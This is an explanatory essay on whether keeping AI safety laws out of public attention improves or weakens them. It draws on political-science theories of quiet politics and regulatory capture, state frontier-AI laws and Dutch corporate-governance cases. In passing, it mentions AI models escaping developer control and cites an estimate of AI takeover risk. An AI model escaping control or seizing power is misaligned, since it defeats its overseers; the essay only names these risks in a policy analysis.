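# Does keeping AI safety rules politically quiet help or hurt their quality?

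## What "politically quiet" means and how to judge a safety rule

AI safety laws require the companies that train the most capable AI models to guard against severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. California enacted one in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. People who work on these laws disagree about whether public attention helps the laws. Some think a safety law passes more easily and is better drafted when few voters are watching. But research on business power suggests that an industry tends to get the rules it wants when few voters pay attention.

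The claim that quiet bills pass more easily comes from American politics in general. In 2021 the writers Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon coined the name "Secret Congress" for the bipartisan bills that pass because hardly anyone notices them. Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring, contrasted these with famous bills, which tend to stall or pass on near party lines. On drafting, Anton Leicht warns in *Seductive Salience*, an essay on AI politics, that attention adds political force but reduces precision. He advises keeping rules that need exact wording away from public attention for as long as possible.

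The opposing worry is regulatory capture, in which rules, or the officials who apply them, come to serve the industry at the public's expense. A company's support for a rule does not prove capture, because the rule may protect everyone else too.

People debating political quiet often confuse whether a rule passes with whether it is any good. A bill may pass because it requires almost nothing of the companies, and a careful one may fail in committee, so a high pass rate alone can't show whether quiet produces good law.

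### What the laws contain

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out how it tests its models for dangerous abilities, what result would count as dangerous, and what it will do if a model reaches that result. It must also report serious incidents to the state (within 15 days in California) and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers from retaliation. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Toward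 a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine such laws, bills and voluntary codes from America and Europe. All nine include a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation, but they differ on outside checks.

### Salience, and what people mistake for it

The usual measure of political quiet comes from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), a study of takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The measure is political salience, defined as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues" (quoted in the review *Quiet politics*). Quiet politics is rule-making on low-salience issues, which officials, firms and specialists settle among themselves. In noisy politics, the issue is salient, and voters, parties and the general press join in. Culpepper expects business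 to do well in quiet politics, mostly because legislators defer to its expertise.

Salience is relative. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that voters have limited time, so when one issue gains importance, others lose it. AI could lose salience because prices went up, even if nobody worried about it less. Salience also differs from opinion. A voter may tell a pollster that AI companies need audits and never think about it again. Many researchers measure salience by counting news articles, which is easier than asking voters but captures what editors find interesting.

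Transparency is a separate matter. A rule is made transparently if the public can see how it is made, whether or not anyone looks. "Secret Congress" is a misnomer, because its bills are public. A commentary from Claremont McKenna College gives the example of postal reform, a bill that anyone could read but few noticed. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) reports Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson's finding that fewer than 1% of citizens took part in public consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The researchers partly blame weak outreach and overly technical materials.

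An issue can also get public attention without transparency, or at least while people push for less transparency. Brexit was the most-watched subject in British politics when ministers and business groups argued that the technical work on withdrawal could not continue under constant scrutiny. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes this as a failed attempt to make the issue quiet again.

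Secrecy is narrower still, because it requires someone to withhold information. A technical annex that only industry engineers can follow is opaque but not secret. California's AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), does allow secrecy: it exempts companies' incident reports from the state's public-records act and gives the public an anonymised yearly summary, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. An accident at a famous company could be in the news for weeks while the company's report on it stayed confidential.

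Public attention can cause partisan polarisation, in which the parties take opposite sides, but either can occur without the other. LegiScan, a bill tracker, classes California's law as partisan, with two Democrats as sponsors (*CA SB53*, 2025). It classes the Illinois law, which has much the same contents plus the audits, as broadly bipartisan (*IL SB0315*, 2026). Presumably few voters in either state could have named either bill, so attention probably does not explain the difference. The attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI did attract attention, but that attention united people. Leicht describes opponents ranging from artists in Nashville to AI pessimists on the right-wing programme *War Room*, who agreed on little else.

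Culpepper's own wording sometimes blurs the difference between low salience and secrecy. Hudson, in *Quiet politics*, quotes a line from the front of Culpepper's book that places quiet politics "in arenas shielded from public view", which sounds like secrecy. But an issue can meet the definition of low salience without being hidden, as long as voters are paying attention to other things.

### Quiet when, and who made it so

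A rule goes through several stages, and public attention rarely stays the same across them. Legislators draft and pass a bill, agencies write the detailed requirements (rulemaking), and then someone enforces them. Attention tends to peak around the vote. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists what California still had to settle a year after passage, including which companies the policy should reach, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The state's emergency office may also issue regulations that let companies meet a federal reporting standard instead of California's, if it judges the federal one at least equivalent. A choice like that could matter more than an amendment the legislature argued over for weeks. Attention can also start low and rise later, as it did for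 accounting rules, which few voters had thought about before the energy company Enron collapsed.

Salience is also partly manufactured. In a March 2014 poll that Morgan and Ibsen cite, 13% of British adults put Europe among their top three concerns for the next election; two years later the country voted to leave the EU. Morgan and Ibsen conclude that salience is "socially constructed", and that issues become more or less salient as scandals break, losers from a deal protest, or firms campaign publicly. German banks, for example, campaigned against European capital requirements by presenting them as a threat to lending for small businesses, and got them loosened.

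Campaigners also try to change AI's salience. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people with the stated hope of raising it and creating demand for policy. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last with every demographic group. Leicht would instead use political money to persuade politicians to talk about something else for a while.

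This makes it hard to compare quiet rules with noisy ones. If companies go public only when they expect to win, or campaigners publicize only the bills that alarm them most, the two sets of rules differed before any publicity began. Public debate also varies in content. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes populist politics as "high-volume, low-content" and says that strong trade unions, as well as businesses, benefit from quiet deals. Quiet politics may therefore favour insiders over outsiders more than business over everyone else.

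### Five tests of a safety rule

When people call a safety law good, they are mostly judging whom it covers, whether an outsider can check compliance, what happens after a breach, whether the text does what its drafters intended, and whether the law lasts while staying open to revision. California's act is a convenient example.

The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the computing threshold in May 2026. About fifteen more fell between that threshold and 10^25 operations, where the strictest tier of European rules begins.

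Outside checking is weak. A large developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to use any. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

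Precision is harder to judge from outside because doing so requires knowing what the drafters wanted. Under the act, the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, is a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury. On a plain reading, a thief who copies the weights and hurts nobody has not triggered that clause. The drafters may have wanted to spare the state many minor reports, or a distinction may have been dropped in negotiation. The reason isn't clear from the text. Critics of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a different complaint, that its fixed computing threshold would eventually cover routine work and miss small models with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

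That complaint is also about durability. SB 53 addresses it with a yearly review, starting by January 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions to the legislature. European officials can move faster because they can place a model below the computing threshold directly in the strictest tier, but this leaves the decision to a few officials at a stage few people follow. A flexible standard lasts longer than a fixed number in a statute, but it is harder to check and leaves more to settle later, out of the news.

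### Who would reject the tests

The tests lean somewhat towards strictness, since wider coverage, an auditor and a heavier fine all count as improvements. Critics of strict AI rules would dispute that. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that rules written for one technology become brittle, entrench the biggest firms and invite regulatory capture, and that ordinary law on injury, contract and crime can already cope. On this view, a specialised AI law is a mistake even if it does well on every test. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object to the cost of state rules and expect them to derail innovation.

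Others share the aim but doubt the heavier tools. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Leicht thinks most heavy-handed safety rules would push companies to use their strongest models only in-house, beyond democratic oversight, and that a second-best rule could therefore be worse than none.

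These objections concern whether a rule's goal is worth pursuing, or worth pursuing this way, while the tests mostly measure how well the rule achieves that goal. Someone who wants no AI-specific law can still use the evidence, because if quiet produces weaker rules, that gives them a reason to favor quiet. The two camps have the least reason to disagree about the precision test, since hardly anyone prefers a rule that misses its own target.

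### Weighing passage against quality

An example with invented numbers shows how the two questions combine. Suppose a strong bill would do 10 units of good a year and has a 10% chance of passing, while a weak bill would do 4 units a year and has a 60% chance. Multiplying chance by value gives 1 for the strong bill and 2.4 for the weak one, so an advocate who can push only one should push the weak bill.

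Now suppose the example covers ten years. If no law passes at first, there is a 50% chance that legislators adopt the strong law after three years, perhaps because of an accident. A weak law already in force might leave that chance unchanged, or it might eliminate it for the rest of the decade because legislators feel they have dealt with AI.

| Opening move | Weak law leaves the way open | Weak law blocks stronger ones |
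|---|---|---|
| Push the strong bill | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Push the weak bill | 50.6 | 38.0 |

Pushing the strong bill gives a 10% chance of ten years at 10 units a year, worth 10 units on average. The other 90% of the time, there is an even chance of passing it later and getting seven years at 10 units, which adds 31.5, for a total of 41.5. If a weak law blocks a later strong one, pushing the weak bill gives a 60% chance of ten years at 4 units, worth 24. The 40% chance that it fails adds 14 from the later chance at the strong bill, for a total of 38. If a weak law doesn't block a strong one, it provides 4 units a year for three years and then has an even chance of being replaced by the strong law, which raises the total to 50.6.

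One assumption about what happens afterwards can therefore erase the weak bill's lead. But if the later chance of a strong law falls below 40%, the weak bill comes out ahead even when it blocks everything else. Two people could agree on a bill's contents and its odds this year and still disagree about whether to support it, because they have different guesses about the politics three years out.

A weak law can block stronger ones through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to CSIS, the White House recommended a light-touch national law in March 2026 that would override existing and future state AI laws. Between states, though, the weaker law has not blocked the stronger one so far, since Illinois required audits less than a year after California left them out. A light law might even improve the odds of a stronger one later. Singer, Ziosi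 and colleagues defend California's act partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws.

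## Why public attention might spoil a rule, and why its absence might

An advocate choosing between a weak bill and a strong one needs some idea of how public attention would affect each. Most of the theory on this predates AI. Writers on Congress and on bargaining have explained how an audience can prevent a compromise, and economists and political scientists who study business have explained how an industry gets the rules it wants when nobody else is paying attention.

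### Why an unnoticed bill can pass

In Slow Boring, Yglesias and Bazelon attribute the Secret Congress effect to the political risk that opposition members take when they vote for a bill. When a popular, well-known bill passes with votes from both parties, the president looks successful, and the president's party gains because people now vote for Congress largely according to what they think of the president. An opposition member who supported the bill has therefore helped the other party, and primary voters, who say they prefer a fighter to someone who gets help for constituents, may punish the member for it. If hardly anyone has heard of the bill, nobody treats it as a presidential win, and the member can support it safely.

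Their examples include a rewrite of federal school policy, a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics and a 2020 law that set tougher standards for shell companies. The last two put new costs on businesses, so quiet lawmaking doesn't always spare industry. They advise advocates to keep party labels off a bill and to teach congressional staff instead of running hashtag campaigns. They think many groups do the opposite because funders want visible signs of progress.

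The mechanism depends on a president getting credit for a measure, which is narrower than public attention. Frances Lee, a scholar of Congress whom they quote, argues that presidents who champion an issue push the parties apart on it. So even an obscure measure can become a partisan target if it has a president's name on it. Few voters could have described President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, yet President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

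The mechanism also explains little about the states that have AI safety laws. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those laws passed, so Republicans could not have blocked them. The mechanism is more relevant to a federal AI law, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate.

Yglesias and Bazelon expect members' "picayune priorities" to distort a quiet bill somewhat, and they don't promise that it will be good. The Endless Frontiers Act, a science-funding bill, gained anti-China language in the Senate. Progressives disliked the language, but it allowed Republicans to vote for the bill.

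### Which way the cause runs

Reporters cover fights, so a bill may get little coverage simply because both parties already like it. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* makes this objection to the theory. On this reading, the water-infrastructure bill that Yglesias and Bazelon cite, and a ban on surprise medical bills, would have passed even with heavy coverage because they were popular.

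Some heavily publicized bills have also passed. In June 2021, Yglesias and Bazelon contrasted the much-covered fight over Biden's infrastructure plan with quiet progress on water pipes. That August, the Senate passed a bipartisan version of the plan with 69 votes. The other counterexample in the Brown Political Review, a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, is weaker because it shows only that a heavily covered proposal can win supporters in both parties, not that it can pass.

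Both accounts could be partly true. To tell their effects apart, we would need cases where attention rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the bill, as when news of a hurricane displaces coverage of a committee hearing. If the objection is entirely right, keeping quiet would not help a contested bill.

Political quiet isn't enough to pass a rule, either, because an obscure bill still needs someone in Congress who wants it badly enough to spend time on it. One long-standing safety proposal would require DNA synthesis companies to check orders for dangerous sequences. The checks are fairly cheap, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions them, and few voters have heard of them, so the proposal ought to be an ideal Secret Congress bill. But the checks were still not mandatory in mid-2026, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of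 the French AI safety group CeSIA.

### Bargaining in front of an audience

An older argument for privacy comes from bargaining theory. The political scientist David Stasavage modelled representatives who negotiate for constituents who are unsure of their loyalty. In public talks, a representative has a reason to take a harder line than the constituents' interests require, because it looks loyal. Some deals that everyone would have welcomed then fail. In private, representatives gain nothing from posturing, so more deals succeed, but constituents can no longer tell when a representative has betrayed them. Whether privacy is better depends on whether failed deals or disloyal representatives are the greater danger.

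The economist Andrea Prat found a related problem with experts in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). If people can see which decision an expert makes, an expert who wants to look competent may do what people expect of a competent expert and ignore private information that points the other way. For example, an official who has learned that a popular safety test misses the most dangerous models might still require it, because requiring it looks responsible and explaining why it fails takes longer than a news item allows. Letting people see the results of a decision doesn't create the same pressure to conform.

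On this reasoning, legislators might negotiate an AI bill in private, provided the public later finds out what the law achieved. California's law comes closer to the reverse, since the bill was public but the companies' incident reports are confidential.

Both models are about whether the public can see the process (transparency), not how much attention it pays (salience). Legislators have little reason to posture without an audience, so an open committee meeting that nobody watches may work much like a closed one. The two still differ, because an opponent can find an old vote years later and use it in an advertisement. Open-meeting laws in American states give researchers one way to test how much these effects matter.

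### Leicht's case for settling precise rules early

Leicht's more AI-specific reason for quiet is that the technology's effects are hard to trace. If drug discovery speeds up, few people will credit AI, but a local layoff is easy to blame on it. The dangers that worry him most, such as misuse in biology or models acting unpredictably, may give little warning before something goes badly wrong. Voters could therefore learn that AI matters without understanding how. He expects that once they believe AI takes jobs, they will blame it for unemployment from any cause.

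Politicians then attach AI to fights they are already having. Leicht's examples include Bernie Sanders, whose campaign against corporate power led him to support a pause in AI development, and Josh Hawley, whose quarrel with big technology companies made him a critic of the AI labs. Leicht argues that how far their proposals get depends more on voters' feelings about the economy, or about Sanders, than on what the models do.

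Leicht mostly calls this volatility. Attention might produce a stronger rule than private talks could, or a strict rule about the wrong thing, and nobody can tell beforehand which. He grants that people who think disaster is likely may reasonably want to take that gamble.

Leicht's advice therefore varies with how much precision a rule needs. Large-scale redistribution in response to job losses could never pass unnoticed, so it needs public pressure. Pressure also works well for blocking proposals, since people who agree on little else can all vote against them. Leicht thinks rules for testing the most capable models, and treaties between governments, need to stay out of the news for as long as possible because a roughly right version could do harm. Where attention is coming anyway, he would prepare politicians in advance. For example, an advocate could persuade them now that a higher corporate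 income tax would be as popular as a special tax on AI usage, and better policy, so that they have the idea ready when voters demand action.

AI rules can miss their targets. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many rules define a frontier model by some measurable feature. Developers then began adding a long extra stage of trial-and-reward training, which produced "reasoning" models that were plainly at the frontier but fell outside many of those definitions. Ball would regulate companies instead, because a company goes out of date more slowly than a model.

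But that example supports only half of Leicht's argument. Officials and specialists chose those thresholds, few voters had any opinion about them, and technical change still made them outdated. Leicht relies heavily on one bill, from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to show that attention itself causes imprecision. He calls the bill incoherent and says even its would-be supporters defend it only for the message it sends.

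Keeping an issue quiet on purpose also delays the public's say, and Leicht admits that this worries him deeply. He answers that in a republic, elected officials may try to work out a solution during their term and then let voters judge their record. He would give them at least until the next presidential election and is confident that the public will get its say.

That answer depends on voters looking back at the deal. They probably will if AI is a major issue by 2028, as Leicht expects. If it isn't, the low attention that made the deal possible will also keep anyone from judging it. Voters may also find some choices hard to reverse, such as a federal law that overrides the states.

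### Small losses and large gains

Attention also affects who lobbies. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups organise badly because each member benefits from the group's work whether or not they contribute. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake can overcome this problem more easily. ProMarket (2021) explains how another economist, George Stigler, drew on Olson to conclude that small groups of producers will organise better than consumers.

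The American sugar programme, for example, keeps sugar prices high by limiting supply. GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023), a review by Congress's audit office, estimates that this costs consumers $2.5 to $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $7 to $10 for each of about 335 million Americans. Producers gain $1.4 to $2.7 billion a year, or about $100,000 to $190,000 for each of some 14,000 farms.

If every farm gave $1,000 a year to defend the programme, which is 1% or less of what the average farm gains, they would raise $14 million. Consumers could match that with about four cents each, but collecting the money would cost more than that. A consumer who spent an evening learning about sugar quotas would use more than $10 worth of time and almost certainly change nothing. The largest 1% of farms, about 140, plant a quarter of the acreage. If gains are proportional to acreage, each of them gets at least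 $2.5 million a year, which is reason enough to pay for the lobbying even if the other 13,860 contribute nothing.

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), made the general claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves it. In his account, politicians act rationally when they grant industries favours. A politician who refuses ten industries will face ten well-funded enemies at the next election, and can't count on the gratitude of consumers who never heard of the favours. Stigler thought informed citizens voting directly would have rejected the oil import quotas of his day, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. He also wrote that making information easier for citizens to get would let weaker preferences count for more, which is close to saying that public attention helps.

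Stigler's evidence was uneven. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways mostly carried long-distance freight that trucks couldn't easily take, and where the roads were good. Those three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. He then tried to predict when states began licensing eleven occupations, from barbers to embalmers. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he expected, and he admitted the results weren't robust.

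Later readers have mostly accepted Stigler's insight but softened his claim. Another ProMarket essay treats "as a rule" as the article's most conspicuous overstatement. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate the two. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman points to rules that may do good on balance and still protect big firms. Large drug companies can afford safety trials more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking rules drove out many small banks.

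An AI safety law could have the same effect if it imposed costs that only the biggest developers could bear. California's law mostly avoids this by reserving its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. Stigler noticed that small firms do better in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%.

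### Widening the fight

In 1980 the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The sugar programme benefits a few farmers and costs many people a little, which Wilson called client politics. With an AI safety law, a handful of developers bear the cost and everyone gets the protection, so an AI company would usually rather avoid a rule such as a mandatory audit. Wilson called this second pattern entrepreneurial politics, because such laws usually need a campaigner, official or journalist to rouse the public, often after a scandal.

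In that position the industry only needs to stop or weaken a rule, which is easier than acquiring one. A federal law that overrode state AI laws and put little in their place would be client politics again, with the developers as clients.

Rousing the public works because it changes who is involved in a conflict. *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) gives the example of a quarrel between Tom and Dick, which changes as soon as Harry joins, whatever he does. The winning side of a small conflict wants to keep others out, while the losing side has a reason to bring more people in. Schattschneider thought people who go to the government for help have often already lost a private dispute.

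The public drawn into a dispute may not be right. In one of Schattschneider's own examples, opponents of public housing sought local referendums on housing projects to change how visible the policy was. He also thought that big conflicts displace smaller ones, so the greatest danger to a cause is a larger and perhaps irrelevant quarrel that draws the public away. This supports Leicht's argument. An advocate who widens an argument about testing AI models may find that the people who join it want to argue about wages or President Trump.

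Schattschneider also noticed that slow, complicated procedures help people who want a wider fight, because each delay gives them another chance to attract public attention. A bill that has to pass two chambers and reach a governor offers several such chances. Technical requirements that an agency writes afterwards probably offer fewer, since most reporters have moved on by then.

### Salience and complexity

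Wilson's scheme leaves out how hard an issue is to understand. In the 1980s Gormley, a scholar of regulation, sorted issues by both salience and complexity and gave a name to the politics of each combination.

| | Simple issue | Complex issue |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Hearing-room politics, in which politicians and citizens' groups are prominent | Operating-room politics, in which politicians care but rely on specialists |
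| **Low salience** | Street-level politics, in which front-line officials and firms sort things out | Board-room politics, in which companies and senior officials settle the matter |

Safety standards for frontier models are complex and most voters never think about them, so they belong in the board room. More public attention alone would only move them to the operating room, where politicians want results but still depend on people who understand the subject. They would reach the hearing room only if someone also simplified the issue or substituted a simpler one. Rules on chatbots for children are probably already in the hearing room.

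This suggests a narrower version of Leicht's worry. Rules become less precise when people simplify an issue, which often but not always happens as it becomes popular. A public that cared a great deal but left the details to independent specialists would avoid much of the problem, though it's hard to say how long it would stay that patient.

### Deference to the people who know

Culpepper's account of quiet politics is mostly about corporate boardrooms. In a passage that *Quiet politics* quotes, he says managers win because they have the capacity to lobby and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. Rival politicians and investors have no equivalent advantages while voters take no sustained interest.

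When no voter is asking about a technical question, legislators gain little by mastering it and might pass it to a committee of experts. Because many of the experts work in the industry, companies might appoint some of the members and managers might fill other seats themselves. Culpepper describes this as a built-in bias towards business, and it doesn't require corruption. A manager may sincerely believe that what suits the company suits the public, and other members may not know enough to disagree. Morgan and Ibsen add that governments generally want business to do well and need companies to tell them what that takes.

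Reporters also defer to executives, because they need someone who can explain a takeover rule and supply a lively quotation. When companies are united, they can sometimes use the press to win even a highly publicized fight. Culpepper recounts how Swiss business associations described a proposed inheritance tax as a killer of small and medium-sized firms. The press took up the phrase, and voters rejected the tax.

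Companies also have power that doesn't depend on quiet, because they decide where to invest and governments plan around those decisions. Loud politics on one subject can even keep public attention off deals on another. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary campaigned noisily on immigration and culture while keeping its bargains with multinational manufacturers out of public debate.

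Culpepper thinks the press is still the main way for people with less money to win, because governments respond when they think voters are watching. But attention puts less pressure on anyone if each side follows its own outlets and those outlets cover different stories.

Deference to companies may be greater with AI than it was with takeovers, because any corporate lawyer can read a takeover rule, but only a developer's staff can see how its unreleased models behave. Outside experts can't learn this by reading more, so a law has to make companies share the information. That is a reason to value disclosure rules even when they require nothing else.

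### Whether these conditions hold for AI

Culpepper expects industry's experts to go unchallenged except where businesses disagree, and AI companies sometimes do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed the bill. A legislator who hears both views at least learns that the question is unsettled. But rivals may still agree on what matters most to all of them, such as how much an outside auditor gets to see.

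Unity doesn't always help business in public disputes. Mark Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. American Affairs' explanation is that the issues that unite business are often ones voters notice. A rule that applies only to AI developers may not fit that pattern, since it could unite one industry while the rest of business stayed out.

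Rules also depend on who opposes them. Stigler found that veterinarians won licensing later in states with a lot of livestock relative to the rural population. He attributed the delay to livestock farmers, a well-defined group of customers with a reason to resist. Leicht thinks AI safety advocates can play a similar role. He says they have well-funded organisations, good policy ideas and established connections in Washington, so this isn't a fight in which "scrappy NGOs fight big tobacco". They have less money than the industry, but they can also point to coming public concern.

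*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of CeSIA, gives figures that point the other way. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Google alone had 10. The UN's climate body has admitted 3,907 NGOs as observers, whereas AI safety governance has about 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people. In the United States, the field has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The meeting figures are for Brussels in 2023 and Leicht is writing about Washington now, so both could be right. The essay also acknowledges a conflict of interest, because CeSIA does the kind of work it asks funders to support.

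Many lawmakers may also know little about the risks. According to the same essay, 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. That number has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. But the essay's author guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If that is right, company experts in private talks would often be speaking to people who have never heard the other side.

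The essay proposes a mostly quiet remedy. It concentrates on convincing officials, through repeated meetings with several independent voices, rather than on raising public pressure. Yglesias and Bazelon would recognise the method. The essay disagrees with Leicht partly about how big a change AI safety needs. It cites a tentative estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a strong international agreement with a slowdown would cut the risk of AI takeover from about 45%, on roughly the present course, to 7%, though he now expects a smaller reduction. Leicht thinks a popular movement for a pause would fail and that any progress towards such cooperation will come through private diplomacy.

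Even outmatched advocates can win concessions in private if companies fear worse rules later. Leicht tells companies that refusing every compromise will drive advocates towards populists and lead to such rules. Suppose a moderate rule would cost a company $10 million a year, a rule written in anger would cost $50 million, and accepting the first would prevent the second. If the company sees a 30% chance of the costlier rule, refusing the moderate one costs it an average of $15 million a year, so it should accept. At a 10% chance, refusing costs an average of $5 million, so it should refuse.

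Leicht wants companies to compromise because they expect public attention later, but he also wants both sides to spend money on keeping AI out of political campaigns. The better the spending works, the less companies have to fear and the less they will concede. It would be safest to spend the money only while talks are making progress, but the companies have more of it and may keep spending after the advocates stop.

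The fear of a harsher rule may also fade once a law has passed. The head of CeSIA thinks that without public attention, the EU's AI Act could lead to no meaningful penalties even for developers who plainly break it, and points to weak enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act against social media companies. A company that accepted a rule to avoid a harsher one has less reason to follow it closely once nobody is threatening the harsher one, and officials have less reason to enforce it.

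## Case histories from corporate governance

Companies sometimes agree to a rule and then ignore it. Some well-documented examples come from corporate governance, the rules on who controls a company and whom its managers answer to. Culpepper based his theory of quiet politics on cases from this field, and critics of hasty lawmaking often cite an example from it too.

A case history can show how an outcome came about, including who sat on a committee, what they declined to discuss and what happened to companies that didn't comply, but it can't show how often such things happen. If managers won 80% of all quiet fights, four cases chosen at random would all go their way about 41% of the time, so a record of four wins out of four is consistent with a true rate of either 80% or nearly 100%. Researchers also don't choose cases at random, because some stories are easier to document or more interesting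 to read.

### Takeover rules in four countries

*Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010) compares France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which had very different rules on hostile takeovers. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Some countries let owners sell companies freely. Others, Culpepper explains, restrict sales because managers, workers and others have made long-term deals within a company. A takeover can undo those deals and cost people their jobs, yet voters rarely pay attention to the rules.

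For *Quiet politics*, Culpepper interviewed participants in some of the decisions and traced how each outcome came about. He tested his explanation against two rivals, that politicians follow the typical voter and that the result depends on which interest groups ally. He concluded that managers of large companies got the rules they favoured in all four countries, "often against substantial political opposition". Party ideology explained little. In *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, Culpepper (2012) points out that Social Democrats in the Netherlands, Sweden, France and Germany readily switched sides on corporate governance.

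Managers in the four countries wanted different things. French companies sold many of the shares they held in one another, which had protected them from unwanted buyers. German managers kept more of their protection, and Germany's takeover law of 2001 let managers resist a bid if their supervisory board agreed. In Japan, government guidelines in 2005 accepted "poison pills", which make a takeover more expensive by letting the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply. Quiet politics, in which voters pay no attention, therefore didn't determine whether a country would open its companies to takeovers.

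Comparing what managers asked for with what they got could overstate their influence, because they may not ask for things they know a government will refuse. Interviews can reveal some of the requests they held back, if people remember them.

### The Peters Committee

The Dutch case shows how managers can win without publicly defeating their opponents. In 1996 the association of share-issuing companies agreed with the Amsterdam stock exchange to set up a committee on the balance of power between managers and investors. Jaap Peters, the retired chief executive of the insurer Aegon, chaired it. The other members came from business, the exchange, universities, and groups representing shareholders and pension funds, but none represented unions.

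Dutch companies have a supervisory board of outsiders above the managers who run the company. The Corporate Governance Committee's draft, in Amsterdam Exchanges' *Summary of the Recommendations Made by the Corporate Governance Committee* (1996), called for supervisory board members who could judge management critically and no more than one former executive on each board. The committee published forty recommendations in June 1997.

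Under Dutch law, a large company's supervisory board chose its own members, appointed the managers and approved the accounts, powers that shareholders would otherwise have had. Many companies had further defences. Some could issue special shares to a friendly foundation during a hostile bid, and others sold investors certificates that paid dividends but carried no vote. The committee asked companies to reconsider limits on shareholders' rights. But the committee took no position on the certificates and left the boards' legal powers alone, as de Jong, DeJong and colleagues (2000) noted in an early draft of *The Role of Self-Regulation in Corporate Governance*.

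It also relied on investors to pressure companies, and it planned only one survey of compliance. In the later version of their study, de Jong, DeJong and colleagues (2001) report that 159 of 208 companies replied and that nothing happened to the other 49. The finance minister said nothing in public about companies that hadn't complied, and the exchange took no steps to enforce the recommendations.

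De Jong and colleagues compared companies before and after the committee's report. Afterwards, companies used one takeover defence less often and newly listed companies were better governed than earlier newcomers, but the researchers otherwise found little effect. They also estimated what the boards' legal powers cost investors, using Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. The ratio was 1.89 for companies without the special board structure and 1.29 for those legally required to have it.

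That gap is probably less certain than it looks, because the law applied only to large companies, which differ from small ones in many ways. The study's findings on takeover defences also changed. Its 2000 draft found that some defences raised a company's value individually and lowered it only in combination, while the 2001 version found that they lowered it. The evidence that companies ignored the committee is stronger than the evidence on how much this cost investors.

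Scholars of corporate finance treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation. But Culpepper, quoted in *Quiet politics*, argues that its results suited the managers who dominated it, because their "highest political priority" was to keep their takeover defences. If a committee asks for better board practice and nobody enforces its requests, companies lose almost nothing, and the government has a reason to wait and see.

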